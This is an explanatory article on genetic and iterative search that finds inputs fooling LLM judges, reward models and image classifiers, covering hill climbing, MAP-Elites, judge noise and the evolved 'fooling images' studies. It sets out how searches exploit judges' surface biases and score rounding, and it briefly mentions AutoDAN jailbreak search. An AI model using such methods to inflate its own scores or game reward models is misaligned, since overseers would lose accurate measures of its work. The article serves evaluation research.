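# Genetic and iterative prompt search that finds inputs fooling LLM judges

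## What is an LLM judge, and when has it been fooled?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce new text. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Because judges are fast, a program can easily search for inputs that fool them. It submits an answer, reads the score, varies the answer, keeps whatever scored best and repeats. Genetic and iterative prompt search work this way, and researchers have used them to look for inputs to which automated graders mistakenly give high scores. One claim is that selection over many rounds reliably finds strange inputs that receive confident wrong scores. Testing this claim requires defining "wrong" and "confident", which is harder for a model that grades essays than for a program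 that sorts photographs.

### Judges, reward models and process reward models

Leaderboards are the most visible everyday use of LLM judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company ranks language models. In one test, AA-Briefcase, a model works through simulated office projects and submits documents. For some checks, an LLM judge reads one submission against one criterion and returns pass or fail. For others, it compares two submissions for the same task on either analysis or professional presentation, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The company uses a panel of three judges from different developers for each verdict, to limit the advantage a model could get from being judged by a member of its own family.

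Grading one output alone is pointwise scoring, and choosing between two is pairwise comparison. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and there are two answers:

- Answer A: "Ice floats because it is lighter than water."
- Answer B: "Ice floats because water expands by about 9 per cent as it freezes, which leaves the ice less dense than the liquid around it."

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. Asked to rate answers from 1 to 10, it might give answer A a 6 and, in a separate call, answer B an 8. A pairwise judge reads both answers at once and returns "B". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes reference-guided scoring, in which the judge grades an answer against a reference answer. A pairwise verdict shows which answer the judge picked, but not by how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes how a judge's forced choice can look decisive even when the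 average pointwise scores of the two answers hardly differ.

A reward model is a model that developers train to give an output a number that stands for its quality. The training data are pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. As *WorldPM* (2025) explains, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r. They then fit the model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

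P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to about 95 per cent. Developers commonly use these scores to train language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a three-part system in which people compare answers, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers receive more reward, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

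A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning trace, the written-out working that leads to a final answer. Developers can use it to check solutions to mathematics problems or to drop unpromising lines of reasoning early. The step scores usually have to be combined into one number, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, lists the mean, the minimum and a weighted sum as options. If a four-step proof has step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, it would fail on the minimum of 0.2 but might pass on the mean of about 0.74, so a search against the mean can succeed despite one bad step.

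"Evaluator" serves below as the general word for any judge, reward model or classifier whose score a search tries to raise.

### The score and the true quality

True quality is what the score is supposed to measure, established independently of the evaluator. For code, that could mean running tests; for arithmetic, comparing the result with a known solution; and for an essay, usually asking people who have not seen the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge's verdict on item x under criterion c as J(x, c) and the correct verdict as y*(x, c). The judge is fooled when J rises without a corresponding rise in y*.

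In ordinary use, an LLM judge's rankings often agree well enough with true accuracy. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had a fairly small judge model compare pairs of responses on five benchmarks without seeing the known answers, then ranked the responding models by their wins. On four of the benchmarks, only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs came out in a different order from a ranking by true accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, 20 per cent did. But almost 60 per cent of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones, and on those pairs Remeli and Hardt found that repetition after the final answer influenced the judge's choice. That influence barely changes a ranking built from thousands of comparisons, but it can decide the outcome in a search, which works on individual answers.

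An edit can also make an answer worse without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues used small edits to scientific claims to test whether seven judges could tell when a claim goes beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the judges were set to keep their verdict on 94.5 per cent of harmless edits, they changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed it. This test covered one rather subtle criterion, and judges may do better on more obvious ones.

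Such errors also bias a model's measured accuracy. If half of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the incorrect ones, the measured accuracy will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct this bias by measuring the judge's two error rates on answers that humans have also labelled. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same on new answers, which is doubtful when a search has selected wrong answers that the judge accepts.

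### When a higher score counts as fooling

Return to answer A, the one that says ice is "lighter than water", with its score of 6. Suppose a search tries two edits. The first produces answer B, with the expansion and the density, and the score rises to 8. The second produces this: "Ice floats because it is lighter than water, a fundamental principle of physical science." Suppose that the score again rises to 8. (Both answers and all the scores are invented.)

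Both edits raise the score by two points. The first improves the answer by explaining something it did not explain before, while the second adds a flourish but no physics. Because the gains are the same, somebody has to read the answers to tell which edit improved the explanation.

A fooling input is one that receives a high or increased score that its quality does not warrant, according to an independent check. At minimum, the evidence must show that the score rose and an independent check must show that quality stayed flat or fell. If the search started from scratch, with no original answer for comparison, the check must show that the input's quality falls short of its score.

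Published studies meet this standard to different degrees. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, count a success whenever a restyled answer scores strictly higher than the original. They take two precautions: they start from answers that are already good, and they use a language model to check that the meaning survives. Most of their edited answers kept more than 90 per cent semantic similarity. That is useful, but a clearer version of the same content may simply be a better answer, so similarity of meaning does not establish that quality stayed flat. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, address the problem directly. They put the judge's score and a separate quality score on a common 0-to-1 scale and compute

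net gain = (change in judge's score) − (change in quality score)

If the judge's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the quality score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the net gain is zero and the judge has not been fooled. Subtracting the rise in quality is right in principle but harder in practice, because the quality score for text is an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. For mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, the quality score is fixed at zero, so any rise in the judge's score counts in full.

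The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the correct verdict has changed. Chen and colleagues point out that changing a quantifier, such as "some basins" to "all basins", can reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. A second LLM judge is a weak check because it may make the same mistakes as the first. The score gain may also be due to chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their own verdict as little as 70 per cent of the time at a high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A search that keeps the best score it sees will keep some lucky ones, and scoring the winner again is an easy precaution.

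### What "confident" can mean

It is fairly clear when an image classifier has been fooled. The classifier gives each label a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. If it gives "bus" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a cat, it has made a confident mistake.

An LLM judge's confidence could be measured in several ways, one of which uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" in a pairwise comparison and treats the larger as the judge's confidence. This is the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence score, but outsiders often cannot access it. Norman and colleagues had to leave calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) out of their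 study of 21 judges because most of the providers do not expose token probabilities.

Another possible sign of a judge's confidence is that it returns the same verdict on repeated runs. Tian and colleagues ask a judge ten times and count the votes for the winning option. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each of 774 reports eight times, and it returned the same verdict all eight times in 91.1 per cent of cases. At temperature zero, a judge that favours "A" by only 51 to 49 will tend to output "A" every time, so unanimity is evidence of confidence only if there was some randomness in the runs. Even then, it is not evidence that the verdict is correct. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested for consistency. Yet it favoured one of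 the two positions in the prompt in about 69 per cent of its comparisons when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders.

A judge can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. A study that reports confident errors therefore needs to specify which signal it measured.

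An integer grade alone rates the answer's quality but doesn't show how confident the judge is in that rating. A judge that prints "9" may have given that token a probability of 0.95, or 0.35 with the rest spread over 7, 8 and 10. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't show confidence either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value of a Bradley-Terry reward has no probabilistic meaning, so at most one can say that the margin between two answers is wide. Process reward models are a partial exception, because some of them output a probability that a step is correct.

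Judges also make confident errors when no one is searching for them. Tian and colleagues ran 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, it differed from their accuracy by an average of about 12 percentage points for the best model and 74 for the worst. GPT-4o was right on about half of the pairs and off by 39 points, and it did worse on the two other measures of confidence. Those models are now old. Using a different protocol, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label on 95.6 per cent of JudgeBench items, which leaves much less room for overconfidence on that test. The baseline is still not zero, so a search deserves credit only for the confident errors it adds.

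### The claim in five parts

The claim that selection over many generations reliably finds strange inputs that get confident wrong scores combines five claims. Each can be true or false independently, so an experiment that supports one may not settle the others.

1. Search finds wrong high scores. The evidence has to be a score gain plus an independent check on quality, as above. A rising curve of judge scores is not enough.

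2. It does so reliably. This is a question about rates: how many starting answers, repeated searches and different evaluators end in a fooling input, with the failures counted. A single spectacular case shows only that the thing is possible.

3. The inputs are strange. A strange input is off-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which developers trained or validated the evaluator. A fluent answer with some flattering padding might fool a judge and still be perfectly ordinary text. Whether strangeness also explains the error, through some version of Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises for it), is a separate question.

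4. The evaluator is confident. Here the evidence has to be a probability or a verdict that holds up over repeated runs with some randomness in them. A grade of 10 out of 10 will not do.

5. Generations matter. A generation is one round of varying, scoring and selecting candidates. For this part to be true, building each round on the winners of the last must find something that the same number of independent attempts would not. The fair comparison gives both methods the same number of calls to the evaluator, because anyone who draws enough samples and keeps the highest score will find some high scores too.

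## How does a search build up a high score over many generations?

The simplest way to get a high score from a judge is best-of-n sampling, which means writing n answers independently and keeping the one that scores best. A search over generations instead starts each new attempt from an earlier one that scored well.

Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that a judge adds 0.2 points to an answer's score for each of twenty surface features that don't improve the content, such as a heading, a confident opening or a closing summary. Each feature appears in a fresh answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so a fresh answer has two of them on average and gains 0.4 points.

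The best of 1,000 fresh answers typically has about 7 features, which are worth 1.4 points. The number of samples needed to beat that score grows quickly. Only about one fresh answer in 140,000 has ten or more features, and the probability that all twenty appear together is 0.1^20, or 10^-20.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing changes one candidate a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) describes a common version, randomized local search. The search starts from a random candidate, then repeatedly makes one small random change and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one.

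In the example, let each trial pick one of the twenty features at random and write it into the answer. If the answer already has that feature, the score stays put and the trial gains nothing. An answer with no features gains one on the first trial. Once it has ten, half of the trials succeed, and when only one is missing, one trial in twenty does. The expected number of trials is therefore

20/20 + 20/19 + 20/18 + … + 20/1 ≈ 72

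This is the coupon collector problem, named after a collector who buys packets at random until the set is complete. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that collecting n items takes n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) trials on average, and applies this result to randomized local search. Progress is fast at first and then slows, with the first ten features taking about 13 trials on average and the last ten about 59. Starting from the best of 1,000 samples, which has seven features, would therefore cut the expected number of trials only from 72 to about 64.

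Hill climbing does so well here because it keeps each feature it finds. It can find the features one at a time, so the total waiting time is the sum of the waits for each. Sampling would practically never produce the same final answer, because it has to find every feature at once and the probabilities multiply. That answer gets all 4 points with no improvement in content, which makes it a fooling input.

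The example makes hill climbing easier, since every edit targets one of the twenty features. If only one edit in ten did so, the search would need about 720 trials. The judge also rewards each feature separately, reports gains as small as 0.2 and always gives the same text the same score, but real judges may do none of these things.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on many candidates at once. Its vocabulary comes from biology, and one generation goes like this:

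1. Start with an initial population of, say, 100 answers.
2. Compute the fitness of each answer, which here is the judge's score.
3. Select parents, favouring the answers with higher fitness.
4. Build new answers by crossover, which combines parts of two parents.
5. Mutate some of the new answers by making small random changes.
6. Copy the best few old answers unchanged into the next population. This is elitism, and it prevents the search from losing its best answer to an unlucky mutation.

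The program then goes back to step 2 with the new population.

Unlike hill climbing, genetic search uses crossover. Among 100 fresh answers from the example, about four will have five or more features. If two parents have five features each and share one, their child certainly gets the shared feature and has a one-half chance of getting each of the other eight. The average child has five features, the same as its parents, but about one child in seven has at least seven. Twenty children would typically include two or three of these. The search has then used 120 scores to reach a level that required about 1,000 with sampling.

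Crossover on text usually swaps sentences or paragraphs, as in AutoDAN, a genetic search for prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Sentences in prose depend on each other more than items in a list of features do, so a spliced answer may contradict itself. Whether that lowers its score depends on how closely the judge checks for coherence.

### MAP-Elites

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to converge on one kind of winner. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes its main method, MAP-Elites, in full. The user first chooses the dimensions along which candidates may differ and divides them into a grid of cells. For answers to an essay question, the dimensions might be length and tone, with three levels of each, giving nine cells.

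The program generates some random candidates, scores them and places each in its cell, keeping only the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate there (or crosses it with another), scores the result and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new candidate takes that cell if the cell is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the one already there.

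A short, blunt answer with a score of 6 can therefore survive alongside a long, formal one with a score of 9, because they are in different cells and never compete. This helps when a very high-scoring answer has to be developed from mediocre ones. Adding a few paragraphs to the blunt answer might produce one that outscores the current answer in a distant cell, but a search that kept only top scorers would already have discarded the blunt answer. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often found a better overall winner than searches that aimed only for the top score, although they described their data as preliminary.

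The choice of cells determines what the search can find. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used one cell for each label that an image classifier could assign, with the classifier's confidence as the fitness. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, edited correct solutions to mathematics problems and used 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit (such as padding the solution with extra "verification" steps) and five edit sizes. Their fitness is the rise in the reward model's score, but it counts only if the edit has turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. This makes the independent check part of the fitness, so a real improvement cannot fill a cell. An empty cell is weaker evidence than a full one, because the search may have missed a fooling edit of that kind. The grid also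 leaves out any kind of edit that its designers did not think of.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

Classical mutation swaps a symbol or a word without regard to meaning, so applying it to prose mostly produces nonsense. A language model can write a sensible variation instead. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program gives the model a candidate and its score, sometimes with notes on recent failures, and asks for a version that might score better. For crossover, the model reads several candidates and writes one that combines their strengths.

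A language model's proposals take far more compute than random changes. Classical searches run millions of quick evaluations over large populations, whereas searches that use a language model often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates. A proposal can even use more tokens than an answer sampled independently, because its prompt includes earlier candidates. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured about six times as many tokens per proposal as per independent sample, which affects any comparison between the two.

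The proposals are also not reliably good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace.

A search can live with many bad proposals as long as the good ones keep what earlier winners had gained. Brandenberger and colleagues prove a version of this in a simple model where each candidate is a number and larger is better. A fresh candidate is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns a parent x into

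μx + random noise

so μ is the share of the parent's value that passes to the child. If μ is below 1, the best value after n attempts grows only in proportion to √(log n), as it does with independent samples. That is very slow: going from a thousand independent draws to a million raises the expected best from about 3.2 to 4.9. If μ equals 1, the best value grows in proportion to n, and if μ is above 1, it grows exponentially. A judge's scale has a top, so exponential growth could not last, but the threshold at 1 is informative.

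In the twenty-feature example, suppose a language model rewrites the whole answer each time and drops each existing feature independently with probability 0.1. An answer with 15 features then keeps them all in only 0.9^15, or 21 per cent, of rewrites. The more features an answer has, the more likely a full rewrite is to drop at least one, which is a reason to ask for small edits.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Classical random mutation showed no comparable convergence. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a tiny programming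 language, so the percentages may not carry over to essays. But if essay rewrites behave similarly, a language model may be good at finding familiar kinds of flattery and poor at finding the strange inputs that the claim about selection predicts.

### When the climb stalls

A search can easily raise its score with the twenty-feature judge because each feature adds to the score on its own. Suppose instead that the judge gives one point for each complete group of five features. An answer with four features of a group then scores the same as an answer with none, so a search that uses only scores cannot favor the answer that is closer to earning the point.

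Computer scientists study this problem with artificial test cases called Royal Road functions. *Convergence of a Recombination-Based Elitist Evolutionary Algorithm on the Royal Roads* (2011) explains that these functions have plateaus, where many candidates share the same score and a search wanders at random. A population can help because crossover can combine a group completed by one candidate with a different group completed by another, a mechanism that *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) analyses. But *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) recounts that a plain hill climber surprisingly beat the genetic algorithm on a simple Royal Road function, which was designed for studying genetic algorithms.

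Whole-number scores create plateaus too. Suppose an answer is worth 6.0 with no features, and the judge rounds to the nearest whole number. One feature raises the answer to 6.2 and two raise it to 6.4, but the judge gives it a 6 both times. A third feature raises it to 6.6, which rounds to 7. A hill climber that accepts only higher scores will reject the first feature and never reach the third. One that accepts ties can reach it, but will also accept edits that remove a feature whenever the rounded score stays the same.

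Someone with access to the judge's token probabilities can get around the rounding by computing an expected score. If the judge gives "6" a probability of 0.8 and "7" a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 6.2; at 0.6 and 0.4 it is 6.4. The printed score is 6 in both cases, and *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that keeping only the most likely score discards this kind of difference. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that expected scores also improve judging, because whole-number scores often tie and miss slight preferences. A search can use these small differences to select inputs that raise the expected score even when the printed score stays the same. The differences may be smaller when the judge reasons before scoring, since the same paper found that reasoning often concentrates the probability on one score.

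A population can also stall when its members become too alike, and selection tends to make them so. If all 100 answers descend from one winner that lacks a particular feature, crossover can't supply it. In one task that Oved and colleagues studied, a program had to schedule 300 transactions, and the top-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling just three. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. A search for fooling inputs might count 69 such results as separate successes even though they all exploit one flaw.

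*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) lists four other studies that report this narrowing when language models drive the search, on tasks ranging from group brainstorming to code for graphics processors. In *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026), forcing the search to pick distinct parents improved every baseline method.

Brandenberger and colleagues prove that diversity is sometimes indispensable. In their problem, the search has to identify a hidden string of n bits. Each candidate is a clue about the string, and crossover combines two clues into a new one. If the search can hold w clues at a time, the number of attempts it needs is roughly

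w + 2^(n − w)

For a string of 30 bits, a search that holds 30 clues needs about 30 attempts, one that holds 20 needs about 1,000, and one that holds 10 needs about a million. Few judges resemble this puzzle. When a judge adds points for each feature separately, as in the twenty-feature example, the search needs only a single candidate.

### Luck in the winning score

In practice, a judge's scores for the same answer vary, although we have assumed so far that they don't. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that when two GPT models scored the same answers 50 times, the scores for a given question had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

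Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 25 candidates are equally good and that the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One of the 25 will come out on top, and its score will be too high by about 1 point on average. Hu and Tang give a general formula for this effect, the winner's curse. For K equally good candidates it reduces to

average overstatement = noise standard deviation × expected maximum of K standard normal draws

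The expected maximum is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.97 for 25, so the overstatement here is 0.5 × 1.97, or about 1 point. With 1,000 candidates, it would be about 1.6 points.

When the candidates differ in quality (the score the judge would give them on average, which may itself be wrong), some of the winner's lead is real. If quality also has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner of 25 will lead the average by about 1.4 points, half from quality and half from luck. The winner can easily change from one scoring to the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times, and the same version or versions came top all three times for only 41 per cent of the tables.

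Noise in the judge's scores also slows the search. In the twenty-feature example, adding a feature raises the true score by 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the search scores each version once, the better version will score higher only 61 per cent of the time. To get the comparison right 95 per cent of the time, the search would have to average about 34 scores per version, and 72 trials would take roughly 2,500 calls to the judge. Noise also makes sampling less effective, since the top scorer among 1,000 fresh answers would typically have about five features instead of seven. The problem is worse on a plateau, where versions have the same true score and any difference in their measured scores is noise.

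A lucky score can last for many generations. With elitism, a program often stores the winner's score and never checks it again, so later candidates have to beat a score inflated by luck. Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops that kept a new instruction if it got more questions right on a small fixed set. The luck came from the choice of questions rather than from a judge's changing verdicts, but the selection works in the same way. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. When the loops started from an instruction that was already competent, scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

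MAP-Elites is especially vulnerable to lucky scores because it keeps the best-scoring candidate in each cell, so a candidate that got lucky stays until another scores higher. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) describes a grid of robot-swarm controllers that had 2,937 entries when each controller got a single trial, but only 823 after re-evaluation. Part of that loss arose because the measurements used to assign controllers to cells were also noisy. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) proposes keeping a small group of candidates in each cell to reduce the effect of any one lucky score.

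The basic remedy is to score the winner again and report only the new scores. With noise of 0.5 points, the average of ten new scores has a standard error of about 0.16. Rescoring several finalists and picking the highest recreates the original problem, because the highest new score is also partly luck. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

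Scoring an answer again with the same judge corrects only for luck. The answer with all twenty features would keep its 4 extra points no matter how many times the judge scored it.

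## What did evolved images first show about confident wrong answers?

Luck has almost no effect on the score when the evaluator is an image classifier, because a trained classifier gives the same image the same probabilities every time. A meaningless picture that gets a probability of 0.99 for "starfish" will get 0.99 again if it is rescored. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for such a picture for every label.

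They ran the search against two classifiers. LeNet, a small network trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, misread fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, chose among 1,000 classes, and its first guess was wrong 42.6 per cent of the time.

### Two ways to encode an image

The searches differed in how they stored an image, which determined how a mutation could change it. The pixel encoding stored every pixel separately. An image for AlexNet had 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. The search started from random static. Each number initially had a 10 per cent chance of mutating, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations.

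The pattern encoding stores a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because mutations change this network, a single one can alter the whole picture. If the horizontal coordinate passes through a bell curve, the picture becomes symmetrical from left to right. If the vertical coordinate passes through a sine wave, the picture repeats from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that people could recognise and that AlexNet often labelled sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would produce recognisable pictures too.

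LeNet classified unrecognisable evolved images as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. With the pixel encoding, each run produced such images for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations. The pattern encoding took only a few generations. Its images had more structure, such as vertical bars for a 1 or a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2, but they still didn't look like digits.

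AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the pixel encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99 per cent or more. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7 per cent on real photographs that it classified correctly.

The pattern images often contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly for many of the images, so the repetition had raised it. A pattern network can produce a repeated motif with one mutation, while a pixel search has to build each copy separately. The encoding therefore determined which of AlexNet's weaknesses the search could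 find in the time available.

The time turns out to matter a good deal. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used the original settings, which allow an average of 8,000 scored images per class for the pixel encoding and 2,000 for the pattern encoding, and then gave both encodings 50,000. The median confidences, in per cent, were:

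| Classifier | Pixels, original settings | Patterns, original settings | Pixels, longer run | Patterns, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9 | 90.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1 | 79.5 | 99.5 | 92.4 |

On AlexNet, the large gap between the encodings disappears in the longer run, so the 2014 pixel search just needed more time. On ViT-B/16, the pixel encoding does better in both the shorter and longer runs. An encoding that works well on one classifier may therefore not work well on another, and a search may fail only because it stopped too early.

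Gupta and colleagues also fooled the three classifiers with a plain hill climber, which uses neither a population nor crossover. It starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 trials per class, its median confidence was between 97 and 99.6 per cent on the three classifiers, and it had changed fewer than 4 per cent of the pixels. The mean on AlexNet was only 75 per cent, which shows that some runs failed.

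### Could people recognise the images?

These images count as fooling inputs only if they don't show what the classifier reports. Nguyen and colleagues judged this largely by looking at the images themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested it by showing 200 people 48 of the pattern images and asking them to guess the machine's label. When choosing between that label and a random one from the set, people picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

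This challenge is weaker than it sounds, because a random alternative is easy to rule out. A yellow-orange blob is more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel, even if it doesn't look much like a bagel. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that when people chose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the machine on only about 10 per cent of the images (chance was 2 per cent). They then ran a new test on ten of the images, with alternatives that shared the same visible features. For example, a glowing orange curve that the classifier had labelled a volcano came with the alternatives lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement was only 28.5 per cent, with chance at 25. For the pixel-encoded digits, agreement was at chance.

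A few images do look like their assigned class. The "chain-link fence" image, for example, looks like a chain-link fence, so its high score is correct. Counting all high-scoring images therefore somewhat overstates the number of fooling inputs, but most of the original finding still holds after the human tests.

### Fooling several networks at once

An image might exploit an accident of one network's training or a weakness that many networks share. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues evolved pattern images against one network and showed them to another. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images on average, but both were at least 99 per cent confident in only 6.1 per cent. For two networks trained to recognise digits, the figures were 46.0 and 27.3 per cent. Networks with different designs agreed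 less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3 per cent of the images evolved against AlexNet.

These transfer figures come from searches that had no access to the second network's scores, so they don't show that a panel of networks would be safe. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search to maximise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average of 90 per cent or more, and the median was 65.2 per cent. An average of 90 per cent requires at least 70 per cent confidence from each of the three networks. The panel lowered the success rate, but the search still found fooling images. The panel was also less varied than it could have been, because two of its members, AlexNet and CaffeNet, have nearly the same design.

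Agreement among networks is also poor evidence that a label is right. Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and asked people to choose between that label and similar-looking alternatives. People chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by chance.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried an obvious response to the fooling images. They added the pattern images to the training data under a separate label, retrained the classifier, and ran the search on it again.

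For digits, they trained a series of fifteen classifiers, each time adding images that had fooled the earlier ones to the training set. Median confidence in the new fooling images dipped to 72.5 per cent for the fourth classifier and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but returned to 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6 per cent. This worked only when the new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, which are themselves simple shapes. In a further test that supports this explanation, the retrained network put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the fooling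 class, although people had bred them to be recognisable, because it had learned to detect the style of the encoding. The second search used the same encoding, so the drop to 11.7 per cent doesn't show how the network would have performed on images made with a different one.

Gupta and colleagues had less success with retraining. The pixel encoding still reached a median confidence of 99.7 per cent on AlexNet and 99.95 per cent on ViT-B/16, although on ResNet-50 it fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. The hill climber, given three times as many trials as before, passed 97 per cent on all three retrained classifiers. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network on the enlarged dataset, so the results are only loosely comparable.

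### Why were the classifiers so confident?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models they tested gave confident wrong answers because they were discriminative. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. It learns where to draw boundaries between classes, and the region on the "starfish" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high probability without resembling any of those photographs.

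A generative model also learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). The two are related by

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

If there are only two labels, and a patch of static has a joint probability of 10^−30 with "bus" and 10^−33 with "cat", then "bus" is 1,000 times as likely as "cat", and its probability given the image is 99.9 per cent. Dividing by p(x), the probability of the image itself, removes the evidence that the image is unlike anything in the training data. A model that also reported p(x) could flag the image.

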